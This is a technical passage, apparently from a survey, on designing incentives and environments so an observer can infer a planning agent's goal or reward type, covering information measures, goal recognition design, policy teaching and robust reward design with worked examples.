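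Accuracy and mutual information can disagree when there are more types. Suppose 16 types are equally likely and behaviour is deterministic. One design splits them into two groups of eight, which gives 1 bit of information and a correct guess 2 times in 16. Another makes two of the types each behave distinctively and the other 14 behave alike, which gives 0.669 bits but a correct guess 3 times in 16. The second design is better for an observer who must act at once. The even split is better if the observer can follow up with new designs, because four suitably chosen even splits identify any type.

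Accuracy can also stay the same when the observer gains useful evidence. At a payment of 2, a second visit to the fork raises mutual information from 0.160 to 0.287 bits but leaves accuracy at 0.731. Two matching turns make the observer more confident in the guess it would have made after the first, and two different turns leave it at even odds. If the observer guesses after two visits, a payment of 2 is no longer best, since payments of about 1.25 and 2.75 both give an accuracy of 0.767.

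Reported accuracies depend on how the observer guesses. In their experiment with five types, Wei and colleagues draw each guess at random from the observer's belief instead of choosing the most probable type. At the fork with a payment of 2, drawing guesses this way would be right 60.7% of the time, compared with 73.1% for choosing the most probable type.

### Divergence between two types

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how fast evidence builds up when one particular type is present. Let $P_i$ be the distribution of type $i$'s trajectories. If the types share their starting states and transitions, these cancel from the likelihood ratio and leave a sum over steps:

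$$D(P_1\,\|\,P_2)=\mathbb{E}_{P_1}\Big[\log\frac{P_1(\rho)}{P_2(\rho)}\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{P_1}\Big[\sum_t D\big(\pi_1(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_2(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

One measure is the average amount that a type 1 learner's behaviour adds to the log-odds on type 1. At the fork, it rises from 0.170 nats (units of the natural logarithm) with no payment to 0.462 with a payment of 2. Each visit adds the same average amount. An observer who starts at even odds needs log-odds of 2.94 to be 95% sure, which takes about 17 visits on average without the payment and about 6 with it.

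The divergence depends on the learner's type. With no payment, a type 2 learner reveals its type faster, at 0.273 nats per visit, because its occasional right turns are strong evidence that it is type 2.

| Payment for right | Mutual information (bits) | Best-guess accuracy | $D(P_1\Vert P_2)$ (nats) | $D(P_2\Vert P_1)$ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.072 | 0.611 | 0.170 | 0.273 |
| 1 | 0.129 | 0.690 | 0.328 | 0.434 |
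| 2 | 0.160 | 0.731 | 0.462 | 0.462 |
| 2.35 | 0.156 | 0.726 | 0.474 | 0.428 |
| 3 | 0.129 | 0.690 | 0.434 | 0.328 |
| 4 | 0.072 | 0.611 | 0.273 | 0.170 |

The divergence of type 1 from type 2 peaks near a payment of 2.35, and the reverse divergence peaks near 1.65. At 2.35 a type 1 learner goes left less often than at 2, but each left turn multiplies the odds of type 1 by 3.19 instead of 2.72. The choice between this divergence and mutual information matters little here, since raising the payment from 2 to 2.35 increases the divergence by 0.012 nats and reduces the mutual information by 0.004 bits.

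KL divergence suits an observer with two types in mind who mainly cares about recognising one of them, such as an intruder among employees. With more types, the teacher has to combine the pairs somehow. An average is risky because the divergence has no general upper limit, so one pair that is already easy to tell apart can dominate it. Mutual information avoids this by comparing each type with the mixture of all types, $\bar P=\sum_i p(i)P_i$:

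$$I(T;Y)=\sum_i p(i)\,D(P_i\,\|\,\bar P)\le H(T).$$

### How long a goal can stay hidden

None of these measures directly counts how many steps pass before the goal becomes clear. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, introduced a criterion that does, for learners that always take an optimal route to one of several known goals. Worst-case distinctiveness (wcd) is the largest number of steps that a learner can take while its route still fits an optimal plan for some other goal. For two goals, with $\Pi(G)$ the set of optimal plans for $G$, it is

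$$\text{wcd}(G',G'')=\max\{n:\text{ some plan in }\Pi(G')\text{ and some plan in }\Pi(G'')\text{ share their first } n \text{ steps}\}.$$

The wcd of the environment is the largest value over all pairs, and a lower wcd is better for the observer. Keren and colleagues give the example of a small airport where passengers enter at the bottom and walk six steps to a gate at the top left or top right. A passenger can walk straight up for four steps before having to turn, so the wcd is 4. Blocking the first upward step forces an immediate turn, which reduces the wcd to 0 without lengthening the shortest route to either gate.

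One way to compute the worst-case distinctiveness (wcd) of two goals is to plan jointly for two agents that head for different goals and get a small discount on every step they take together. The discount is too small to make a detour worthwhile, so the best joint plan keeps both agents on optimal routes and separates them as late as possible. The wcd is the length of the shared part.

At the fork, any payment strictly between 1 and 3 makes the two types of best-action learner take different first turns, so the wcd is 0, mutual information is 1 bit, accuracy is 1 and the KL divergence is infinite. At any other payment both types may take the same turn, and the wcd is 1. Since payments of 1.1, 2 and 2.9 all score the same, the designer has to choose among them by cost.

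The definition relies on optimal behaviour. A soft-optimal learner takes every action with some probability, so no finite route rules out a goal and the wcd is useless. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo, 2024) allows limited mistakes by letting $\Pi(G)$ include every plan whose cost is at most $b$ times the optimum. With $b=1.5$, the wcd of the airport rises from 4 to 6, and the barrier no longer helps. A passenger can step left, go up one square, step back to the middle and continue to the top. This route takes six steps and ends two steps from either gate. *Stochastic Goal Recognition Design Problems with Suboptimal Agents* (Wayllace and Yeoh, 2022) limits the number of suboptimal actions instead.

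People often stray from the shortest path. In *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024) had people navigate small grids. A model that assumed shortest paths predicted 71% of their moves, while a model trained on human play predicted 84%. The researchers therefore also measured how accurately an observer could guess the goal after seeing a given fraction of the route. This measure captures timing as well as accuracy and doesn't require optimal behaviour.

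The worst case may also be rare. A passenger who picks at random between equally short next steps walks up only 0.94 squares on average before turning, although the wcd is 4. Wayllace, Hou and Yeoh, in *New Metrics and Algorithms for Stochastic Goal Recognition Design Problems*, propose an expected-case version of the wcd that weights routes by the prior probability of the goals they lead to. In one of their grids, blocking one action cut the expected cost before the goal became clear from 10 to 8.9, while the worst case stayed at 10.

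They also found that checking goals in pairs can miss ambiguity when there are three or more goals and actions have random outcomes. In their example, chance sends the agent to one of two places, and at each place its next step separates one pair of goals but not another. The pairwise calculation gives 1.5 ambiguous steps, although the agent can take two on either route. Their corrected version tracks the whole set of goals that remain possible.

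For an observer who misses some actions, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2016), in *Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions*, count the steps until the observed part of the route reveals the goal. Entropy can also account for timing when an observer needs a quick answer on average rather than a guarantee. Xu and Yin (2019), in *Goal Identification Control Using an Information Entropy-Based Goal Uncertainty Metric*, measure the uncertainty left after each possible action. They found that this measure alone gave no credit for separating goals early, so they added a discount that makes later steps count less.

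### Learning the reward or only a good policy

An observer may want to know the learner's reward only to act well on the learner's behalf, in which case it can ignore any uncertainty that doesn't affect what it should do. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) has one criterion for learning the reward and another for acting well. The first, Reward-EIG, is the mutual information between the next demonstration and the reward. The second, PAC-EIG, is the mutual information between the next demonstration and the mistakes in the observer's current policy.

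A policy is probably approximately correct (PAC) if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, its expected return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. In each state, Bajgar and colleagues classify each alternative action as no better than the policy's choice, better by less than $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$, or better by at least that much. The threshold works because a loss below $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$ at every step adds up, after discounting, to less than $\varepsilon$.

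Suppose the observer will later choose a path for the learner at the fork, with no payment on offer. Left is best for both types, so the observer already knows which path to choose, and PAC-EIG is zero at every payment. Reward-EIG, however, is positive at every payment and highest at 2. If type 2 instead valued left at $-1$, the best path would depend on the type, and payments would score higher on both criteria for helping to tell the types apart.

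### What makes up the KL divergence

For soft-optimal learners, Wei and colleagues rewrite the KL divergence in terms of the rewards that each type collects. They start from a reference policy $\pi_0$, such as choosing uniformly at random, and the trajectory distribution $\zeta$ it produces. Let $G_i(\rho)$ be the discounted return of trajectory $\rho$ under $R_i+x$, and suppose that type $i$ produces trajectories with probability

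$$P_i(\rho)=\frac{\zeta(\rho)\exp(G_i(\rho)/\tau)}{Z_i},$$

where $Z_i$ makes the probabilities sum to one. When we take the log-ratio of $P_1$ and $P_2$, $\zeta$ cancels. Averaging over type 1's trajectories gives

$$D(P_1\|P_2)=\frac1\tau\,\mathbb{E}_{P_1}[G_1-G_2]+\log Z_2-\log Z_1.$$

Taking the logarithm of $P_i/\zeta$ and averaging over type $i$'s own trajectories gives $\log Z_i=\mathbb{E}_{P_i}[G_i]/\tau-D(P_i\|\zeta)$. After substituting this for both types, the terms in $\mathbb{E}_{P_1}[G_1]$ cancel:

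$$D(P_1\|P_2)=D(P_1\|\zeta)-D(P_2\|\zeta)+\frac1\tau\Big(\mathbb{E}_{P_2}[G_2]-\mathbb{E}_{P_1}[G_2]\Big).$$

The last term, the cross-reward value gap, compares how well the two types do as measured by type 2's reward, including the payment. The other two terms compare how far each type departs from the reference policy.

The assumed form of $P_i$ is more restrictive than it looks. It treats the learner as choosing whole trajectories, including the outcomes of chance events, which a real policy can do only if transitions are deterministic. Discounting causes another mismatch, because the formula then describes a learner whose choices become more random as the episode goes on. We can repair the result by weighting the divergence at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$:

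$$D_\gamma(\pi\|\pi')=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi'(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

A soft-optimal policy satisfies $\tau\log(\pi_2/\pi_0)=Q_2-V_2$, where $Q_2$ and $V_2$ are type 2's soft values relative to $\pi_0$. If we substitute this into $D_\gamma(\pi_1\|\pi_2)$, the values at successive states cancel, leaving the same decomposition with every $D$ replaced by $D_\gamma$. This version also holds for random transitions. Wei and colleagues use the $\gamma^t$ weights when they interpret $D(P_1\|\zeta)$, but the ordinary KL divergence in their objective weights all steps equally. The observer should prefer equal weights, because an action at step 20 is as good a clue as one at the start, but $D_\gamma$ with $\gamma=0.9$ gives it only 12% as much weight.

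Wei and colleagues describe maximising the divergence as equivalent to maximising the value gap, but their decomposition also contains the other two terms, which matter at the fork. With no payment, those terms contribute 0.3913 and the gap contributes $-0.2215$, for a total of 0.170. The gap is negative because type 1 goes left more reliably than type 2 and so collects more of type 2's reward than type 2 does. A teacher who maximised the gap alone would pay about 3.2, where mutual information is only 0.118 bits.

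They also remark that if both types stay close to the reference policy, the two divergences from it are near zero and only the gap remains. But the gap is near zero as well, so we have to compare how fast the terms shrink. Let $g_i$ be $G_i/\tau$ minus its average under $\zeta$, and let it be small. Then $P_i\approx\zeta(1+g_i)$, and to second order, with variances and covariances taken under $\zeta$,

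$$D(P_1\|\zeta)-D(P_2\|\zeta)\approx\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(g_1)-\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(g_2),$$

$$\frac1\tau\Big(\mathbb{E}_{P_2}[G_2]-\mathbb{E}_{P_1}[G_2]\Big)\approx\operatorname{Var}(g_2)-\operatorname{Cov}(g_1,g_2).$$

Both are second-order, so dropping the first is justified only when the two variances are nearly equal. The sum is $\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(g_1-g_2)$, which is never negative, even when the gap is. At the fork with a temperature of 10 and no payment, both types go left slightly more than half the time. The divergence is 0.0049, the gap term is $-0.0049$, and the terms omitted from the remark total 0.0099.

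The expansion also shows that a teacher who maximised the gap term would keep raising the payment without making behaviour more informative. The payment adds the same amount to both types' returns on any given trajectory, so it cancels from $g_1-g_2$ and, to this order, has no effect on the divergence. The gap term at the fork, however, is approximately $(x-1)/(2\tau^2)$, which keeps growing with the payment.

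## Incentives that lead a learner to reveal its goal

Policy teaching is the problem of choosing payments that make a learner adopt a policy the teacher wants. The right payments depend on the learner's reward, which the teacher usually doesn't know but can infer from how the learner responds to offers. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, argue against asking the learner directly, because people find it hard to put a value on individual states and have thought about few of the policies open to them, and because questioning them is intrusive.

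Payments also reveal how strongly a best-action learner prefers an option. Its ordinary choices show only what it prefers, but a payment in known units fixes the scale. In Zhang and Parkes's example of a car buyer, a teacher that misjudges the scale might offer a five-dollar discount and expect it to change the decision.

### Paying for a fixed policy

It helps to start with a teacher that knows the learner's reward and wants one particular policy $\pi_T$. In this model both the reward $R(s)$ and the payment $x(s)$ depend only on the state. Let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under policy $\pi$, and $P_a$ the matrix when the learner takes action $a$ everywhere. Following $\pi_T$ forever gives the values $(I-\gamma P_{\pi_T})^{-1}R$. The immediate reward is the same for every action, so $\pi_T$ is optimal if, in every state, its action leads to at least as much expected value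 as any other action does:

$$(P_{\pi_T}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{\pi_T})^{-1}R\;\ge\;0\quad\text{for every action } a.$$

With $\pi_T$ fixed, this condition is linear in the reward. The cheapest payments therefore come from a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently:

$$\min_{x\ge 0}\;V_x(s_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad (P_{\pi_T}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{\pi_T})^{-1}(R+x)\ge\varepsilon,\qquad V_x(s_0)\le D_{\max}.$$

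Here $V_x=(I-\gamma P_{\pi_T})^{-1}x$ is the expected discounted payout, $s_0$ is the starting state and $D_{\max}$ is the budget. The first constraint applies in each state to every action except the target's. The small margin $\varepsilon$ rules out ties.

Incentives that depend only on the state, however large, cannot induce some policies. Suppose there are two states, and in each the learner can stay or move to the other. Staying in both is strictly best only if each state is worth more than the other, which is impossible. Incentives for particular actions remove this obstacle, since the teacher can reward staying itself.

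### Offer, watch, discard, offer again

When the teacher doesn't know the reward, Zhang and Parkes use a procedure they call active indirect elicitation:

1. Watch the learner without payments, and discard every reward for which its policy would not be optimal.
2. From the rewards that remain, pick a guess $\hat R$ for which some affordable payment $\hat x$ would produce the target policy.
3. Offer $\hat x$ and watch the learner's new policy $\pi'$.
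4. If $\pi'$ is the target, stop.
5. If not, the guess was wrong. Keep only the rewards $R$ for which $\pi'$ is optimal under $R+\hat x$, and go back to step 2.

If no remaining reward has an affordable payment that would work, the teacher gives up.

Suppose a best-action learner at the fork values left at an unknown amount between 0 and 4, and the teacher wants the smallest incentive that makes it go right. The teacher offers 2 and the learner still goes left, so left is worth at least 2 and the teacher discards the lower values. The teacher then offers 3 and the learner goes right, so the teacher discards the values above 3. A teacher that didn't need to keep the incentive small could have offered slightly more than 4 at the start. With many states, that can backfire, because a learner given a large incentive for a square on the way home may stay there.

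A single response is also more informative than a single answer to a question, because it is a whole policy and gives a constraint for each action the learner passed over in each state.

The procedure always ends. Since $\hat x$ would have produced the target with margin $\varepsilon$ to spare, a failure rules out the guess and also a small cube of rewards around it, and only so many cubes fit into a bounded set of rewards. That argument alone allows a number of rounds exponential in the number of states. Zhang and Parkes get a far better bound by always guessing the centroid, the centre of mass of the remaining set. Any cut that excludes the centroid of a convex set removes at least $1/e$ of its volume, or about 37%, so the number of rounds is at most

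$$|S|\log_b\frac{R_{\max}}{\delta},\qquad b=\frac{1}{1-1/e},\quad \delta=\frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{2\gamma},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. With 100 states, $R_{\max}=1$, $\gamma=0.7$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this comes to about 1,340 rounds.

In practice the procedure needs far fewer rounds. Finding the exact centroid is intractable, and estimating it by sampling takes time that grows as the sixth power of the number of states, so Zhang and Parkes offer a faster rule. It picks a guess well inside the remaining set and a payment that would produce the target by a wide margin, so that a failure rules out much of the set. In simulations where an advertiser wants a website's owner to arrange links in a certain way, the rule took about 10 rounds on average for problems with up to 100 states.

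Zhang and colleagues identify the conditions these guarantees need when the teacher can change any aspect of the environment. With a finite list of types, each failed offer eliminates at least one type, so the number of rounds is at most the number of types plus a logarithmic term for the search over how good an outcome to aim for. With a continuous range of rewards, the predicted response must stay the same under small changes to the reward, and the logarithmic bound also requires the set of remaining rewards to stay convex. *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) extends the method to a teacher that sees only part of the behaviour or has only a partial target policy.

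### Choosing which policy to teach

Often the teacher has its own reward for each state rather than a single target policy. It wants to induce the policy that earns it the most within its limit on incentives. Zhang and Parkes show that this value-based version is NP-hard even when the teacher knows the learner's reward, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

The proof turns the knapsack problem into a teaching problem. The learner passes a row of items and takes or leaves each one. Carrying item $i$ lowers the learner's reward by $c_i$ and is worth $v_i$ to the teacher, so the teacher has to add a reward of $c_i$ to get it carried. With a fixed budget for added rewards, choosing which items to reward is the same as choosing which to pack into a bag of limited capacity.

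Zhang and Parkes solve the problem with a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. A variable $X_{sa}$ equals 1 if the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. The constraints

$$V(s)\ge Q(s,a),\qquad V(s)\le Q(s,a)+M(1-X_{sa}),$$

with a large constant $M$, force $V(s)=Q(s,a)$ for the chosen action and leave the others free to be worse. On a 2008 desktop computer, problems with 16 states took about 20 seconds and problems with 20 states took 4 to 7 minutes. That is slow growth for a problem with 20 states and 5 actions, which has about 95 trillion policies, but it's still exponential.

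Here the elicitation procedure can no longer stop at a correct prediction, because the learner may do what the teacher predicted while a better policy is still available. The teacher instead records the best payments so far and considers only guesses under which it could improve on them by at least $\kappa$. When no such guess remains, the best payments found induce a policy whose value is within $\kappa$ of the best the teacher could guarantee to induce with margin $\varepsilon$.

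The test case is a child walking home from school across a small grid. Left alone, the child goes to the park and stays there. The parents want the child to come home, preferably without stopping at the park, but their budget is usually only enough to get the child home after a stop there. The best rule for choosing guesses needed fewer than 7 rounds on average at every problem size, and the weaker rules averaged under 15 on the larger problems. Each average covers only 10 random instances, and the simulated child plans perfectly.

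### When the cheapest payments reveal the type

Elicitation adjusts its offers as it learns, and doing this at the lowest cost is very hard in general. In *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design*, Savas, Gupta and Topcu (2020) study a teacher that wants to lead a learner of unknown type to a target state, whatever that type is, while minimising the expected payout to the most expensive type. They prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard when offers may depend on the learner's past actions. This means it is at least as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory, and probably harder than NP-complete problems. If the teacher must fix its offers in advance, the problem becomes NP-complete, even when every action has a deterministic outcome.

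The teacher can easily find a safe solution by picking a route and paying enough for each step to satisfy the most reluctant type, but this can waste money. Suppose two paths lead to the target and the learner would rather do nothing. One type needs more than 1 to take path A and more than 3 to take path B, while the other needs more than 3 for A and more than 1 for B. Paying for path A alone takes 3.1. Offering 1.1 on both paths gets either type to the target for 1.1, and each type takes a different path. The teacher cares only about cost, but its cheapest offer also reveals the learner's type. Savas and colleagues' proofs rely on cases like this, in which keeping costs down may require the teacher to learn the true type.

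The difficulty disappears if one type always needs the largest incentive, because the teacher can then plan for that type alone by solving a linear program. At the fork, a teacher that wants the learner to go right must offer type 1 more than 3 but type 2 only more than 1, so type 1 is the dominant type. Knowing the learner's type would let the teacher offer type 2 less, but it wouldn't lower the worst-case cost.

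### Paying for information

The best payment for controlling a learner can differ from the best one for learning about it. If learners at the fork always take their best action, a payment of 3.1 makes both types go right, so the teacher has complete control but learns nothing about the learner's type. A payment of 2 makes the two types choose differently, so the teacher can identify the type from the choice.

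Wei and colleagues design payments to separate the types. Their teacher posts one public set of payments before the learner starts, then observes it through noisy sensors. The payments are chosen to minimise the remaining entropy over types plus a weighted cost, $H(T\mid Y)+\lambda h(x)$. Unlike in policy teaching, the teacher makes no further offers, so it doesn't adapt to what it observes. The types can differ in ability as well as in reward. In one example, a test for remote robot operators, everyone wants to finish the task, but the less skilled operators lose control more often. Every type responds with a soft-optimal policy, and the teacher starts from zero payments and follows the gradient to a local optimum. Each step takes polynomial time. The hardness results above concern the cost of steering, so they don't establish how hard it is to find the globally most informative payments.

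Wei and colleagues' first experiment uses an 8-by-8 grid with two types that differ only in how much they value reaching the same corner, which is worth 1 to one type and 0.5 to the other. The observer sees every move and adds up the log-likelihood ratios of the actions, naming type 1 if the total is positive and type 2 if it is negative. Accuracy rose as the payments improved and was higher with longer observed trajectories. The KL divergence between the types rose with the teacher's budget and then levelled off.

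A short calculation shows why more money eventually stops helping. Let $\Delta(\rho)$ be the difference between the two types' returns on trajectory $\rho$, divided by the temperature. The shared payment cancels from $\Delta$, and under Wei and colleagues' exponential form for the trajectory probabilities,

$$D(P_1\|P_2)=\mathbb{E}_{P_1}[\Delta]+\log\mathbb{E}_{P_1}\big[e^{-\Delta}\big].$$

Payments can change only how often type 1 takes each trajectory. If $\Delta$ varies over a range of width $c$, the divergence can't exceed

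$$\frac{c}{1-e^{-c}}-1-\log\frac{c}{1-e^{-c}}.$$

At the fork, $c$ is 2 and the ceiling is 0.474 nats, which the incentive of 2.35 reaches. In the grid, if the corner gives its reward only once, the types' returns differ by at most 0.5, so at a temperature of 0.1 the ceiling would be 2.42 nats per trajectory, however large the teacher's incentives are.

The second, harder experiment uses a random 10-by-10 grid with 20 obstacles and 12 flags, some yellow and some red. Reaching any flag ends the trajectory. Twelve sensors each cover part of the grid and miss a learner within range 5% of the time. The learner starts in a random square and is one of five equally likely types.

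| | Type 0 | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Type 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of slipping sideways | 5% | 20% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Reward for a yellow flag | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward for a red flag | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward for each step | −0.5 | −2 | 0 | −1 | −0.1 |

The teacher may pay for any of the four moves in 20 randomly chosen squares, which gives it 80 payments to set. With $\lambda=0.1$, the optimised payments cut the remaining entropy from 2.05 to 0.87 bits, out of a maximum of 2.32, and raised the mutual information, which measures how much the observer learns, from 0.28 to 1.46 bits. The posted payments add up to 5.26, somewhat more than the 4 that a red flag is worth to type 2. The teacher could pay out more than 5.26, because a learner collects a payment every time it takes the paid action.

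Wei and colleagues also measured how often the observer identified the right type, using 100 trajectories per type. Average accuracy over five runs rose from 28.7% without payments to 57.1% with them (chance is 20%). Without payments, the observer tended to label types 0, 2 and 4 as type 2, and its guesses for type 1 were close to random. These accuracies are consistent with the entropies. The observer draws its guess from its belief, so with the average of 0.87 bits of uncertainty that remains under payments, it must be right at least 55% of the time.

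The gain is large, but it is measured only against a baseline with no payments. Without a comparison to random payments, or to a simple rule such as paying for moves near the sensors, it's hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the optimisation. The setup also makes the observer's task much easier, because the observer knows the five possible types exactly, including their slip rates and temperature, and the simulated learners respond just as its model predicts.

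### If the model of the learner is wrong

A real learner may break ties in an unexpected way, value the incentive differently from the teacher, or plan badly. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, design incentives that tolerate all three. In their main example, a network defender plants decoys and wants an attacker to target one, and the incentive is how valuable the decoy looks.

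In one example grid, the learner can walk to a goal with a reward of 3, or to a goal with a reward of 2 through a square where the teacher can add a reward of up to 1. If the teacher adds the full 1, both routes give a total of 3. The teacher then fully achieves its objective if the learner takes the second route, and gets nothing if it takes the first. The teacher can't break the tie in the usual way, by adding slightly more reward, because it has already used its whole budget.

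Wu and colleagues look instead for a payment in the interior of the region that produces the desired behaviour. The margin of a payment is the largest $c$ such that the behaviour stays optimal when the payments change by up to $c$ in total. They prove that a payment with a positive margin exists exactly when the teacher could get its best outcome, with ties broken in its favour, without spending the whole budget. In the grid, spending the full budget of 1.5 gives a margin of 0.5, so the learner could undervalue the payment by almost 0.5 and still take the route the teacher wants.

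A margin also limits the damage from a learner that is soft-optimal when the teacher expected a perfect one. The teacher still gets at least a fraction

$$1-\frac{2\tau\log|A|}{b(1-\gamma)}$$

of the payoff it planned for, where $b$ is the gap in the learner's payoff between its best deterministic policy and the best one that isn't optimal. With four actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and $b=1$, the guarantee is 72% at a temperature of 0.01 and disappears above 0.036. So it covers learners that are nearly perfect and not much else.

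To find the payment with the largest margin, Wu and colleagues first compute the best payoff the teacher can get, then hold the payoff there and maximise $c$ with a mixed-integer linear program. The program describes the learner's behaviour by $m(s,a)$, the expected discounted number of times it takes action $a$ in state $s$, because both sides' payoffs are linear in $m$. Checking every nearby payment would need infinitely many constraints. But the payments that make $m$ optimal form a convex set, so it's enough to raise and lower each payment by $c$, one at a time. For each altered offer, with total reward $r$, the program needs a value function that satisfies

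$$V(s)\ge r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')],\quad\text{with equality wherever } m(s,a)>0.$$

The second part requires that either the learner never takes the action or the action is optimal, and the whole-number variables encode this choice. In experiments, the payments were more robust than those from a standard method in every test case, and the extra computation was reasonable.

Their guarantee applies only when the teacher wants the learner to reach the squares where the teacher can offer an incentive. Suppose instead that the teacher wants the learner to pass through some other square, and that two equally good routes lead to the incentive, but only one passes through that square. Changing the incentive never breaks the tie. The teacher then needs the learner's whole reward function, not just the incentive, to lie inside the right region.

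Wu and colleagues consider a single known learner, but their idea also applies to telling types apart. The smallest payments that separate best-action types at the fork are just above 1 and have almost no margin. A payment of 2 has a margin of 1, so it still separates them if the learner values it at anything between 1 and 3.

With soft-optimal types, the observer also needs the right model to interpret what it sees. Suppose the observer assumes a temperature of 1 and the true temperature is 2. A payment of 2 is still the most informative. But after two left turns, the observer puts the probability of type 1 at 0.881, when using the true temperature would give 0.731. Even with a robust payment, the observer therefore has to estimate the temperature or allow for uncertainty about it.

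Another response is to assume less about the learner. Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, design extra rewards that steer a group of learners towards desired policies when the teacher doesn't know in advance how they learn. As in policy teaching, the aim is to control the learners' behaviour.

### If the learner hides its type

The best-response assumption excludes learners that turn down a reward so that they can pass for another type. An intruder among employees would have an obvious reason to do this.

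At the fork, a best-action learner of type 2 goes left when there is no payment, so it can pass for type 1 without losing any reward. With a payment of 2 for going right, it must give up 2 to collect 1 by going left, so it loses 1 unit of reward per visit by imitating type 1. Informative payments therefore separate honest learners by type and make a learner give up reward to imitate another type.

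A step in Wei and colleagues' derivation shows that a soft-optimal learner that departs from its optimal distribution of trajectories loses exactly $\tau$ times the KL divergence of the distribution it follows from the optimal one. Type 2 therefore loses $\tau D(P_1\|P_2)$ if it copies type 1. At temperature $\tau = 1$, this loss is 0.170 with no payment and 0.462 with a payment of 2. A teacher that maximises this divergence also maximises what type 2 loses by posing as type 1.

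The reward that type 2 gives up to disguise itself has a limit, though. At the fork, type 2 prefers right only if the payment $x$ exceeds 1, and type 1 keeps going left only if $x$ is below 3. Between these values, type 2 gives up $x-1$ by going left, which is always less than 2. If staying hidden is worth 5 to an intruder that passes the fork once, no public payment will expose it. Raising the payment towards 3 also leaves less margin for error. At a payment of 2.9, type 2 gives up 1.9 by going left, but a type 1 learner that overvalues the payment by slightly more than 0.1 will go right and look like an intruder.

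The policy-teaching papers consider a different motive, getting better offers later. Suppose the teacher wants the learner to go right and starts with an offer of 1.1. A type 2 learner that accepts gains 0.1 over going left. If it refuses, the teacher concludes that left is worth at least 1.1 to the learner, mistakes it for type 1 and raises the offer to 3.1. By refusing, the learner loses 0.1 once but gets 2 more on every later visit.

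Zhang and Parkes leave strategic learners as an open question in their value-based paper. In the companion paper on fixed policies, they state that a forward-looking learner may misrepresent its preferences, but that a simple teaching rule still produces the target policy if the learner is patient enough and the target is affordable. Zhang and colleagues explain why in a special case where the teacher wants one particular behaviour and the learner prefers every possible change over leaving the environment as it is. The learner may hold out for a while, but it would lose the payments if the teacher gave up, so a sufficiently patient learner eventually does what the teacher wants.

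That result guarantees the teacher's control over the learner's behaviour, but not that the teacher identifies the learner's type. In the example, the type 2 learner does end up going right, as the teacher intended, but the teacher believes it is type 1 and provides an incentive of 3.1 when 1.1 would have been enough. To guarantee that an observer learns the type, the model would have to let the learner's reward depend on what the observer comes to believe. The inner problem would then change from planning in a fixed environment to a game between the learner and the observer.

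## Deriving the gradient for a learner that plans fully

A teacher that faces an honest learner can work out how much a payment would help before offering it. The tool is the hypergradient, the gradient of the teacher's score including the effect that passes through the learner's best response. For a soft-optimal learner that plans all the way ahead, the hypergradient has an exact formula. Let $x_k$ be the payment for one particular action in one particular state. The chain rule gives

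$$\frac{dI}{dx_k}=\sum_i\sum_{s,a,b}\frac{\partial I}{\partial\pi_i(a\mid s)}\;\frac{\partial\pi_i(a\mid s)}{\partial Q_i(s,b)}\;\frac{\partial Q_i(s,b)}{\partial x_k},$$

where $\pi_i$ and $Q_i$ are the soft-optimal policy and action values of type $i$. Reading from right to left, the payment changes the action values, the action values change the policy, and the policy changes what the observer can infer. The teacher then subtracts $\lambda\,\partial h/\partial x_k$, the marginal cost of the payment. If a type values the offer at $g_i(x)$ instead of $x$, as Wei and colleagues allow, the derivative of $g_i$ enters that type's part of the sum as well.

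### From payments to action values

The payment enters the soft value equations as extra reward:

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+x(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')],\qquad V(s)=\tau\log\sum_b\exp\big(Q(s,b)/\tau\big).$$

Differentiating $V(s)$ with respect to $Q(s,b)$ gives $\pi(b\mid s)$. Write $D_k(s,a)$ for $\partial Q(s,a)/\partial x_k$, and let $x_k$ be the payment for action $\tilde a$ in state $\tilde s$. Differentiating the equation for $Q$ then gives

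$$D_k(s,a)=\mathbf 1[(s,a)=(\tilde s,\tilde a)]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\sum_b\pi(b\mid s')\,D_k(s',b)\Big],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

This is the ordinary equation for the action values of a fixed policy, in an imaginary problem where the reward is 1 for taking $\tilde a$ in $\tilde s$ and 0 otherwise. So $D_k(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times the learner takes $\tilde a$ in $\tilde s$ if it starts with $a$ in $s$ and then follows its policy. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves the equation and gives this interpretation.

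In the version of the fork where the left path leads to a room with a single exit, a reward of 1 for leaving the room raises the value of going left by $\gamma=0.9$ and leaves the value of going right unchanged. Repeated visits make the effect larger. If a learner can stay where it is or leave for good, and it stays half the time, a reward for staying has $D=1+0.9\times0.5\times D$, so $D\approx1.82$. If it stays 99% of the time, $D\approx9.17$.

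The equation contains the learner's policy but not its derivative, even though the payment also changes the policy. The learner's policy already maximises its value, so a small change in the policy has no first-order effect on that value. Economists call this the envelope theorem.

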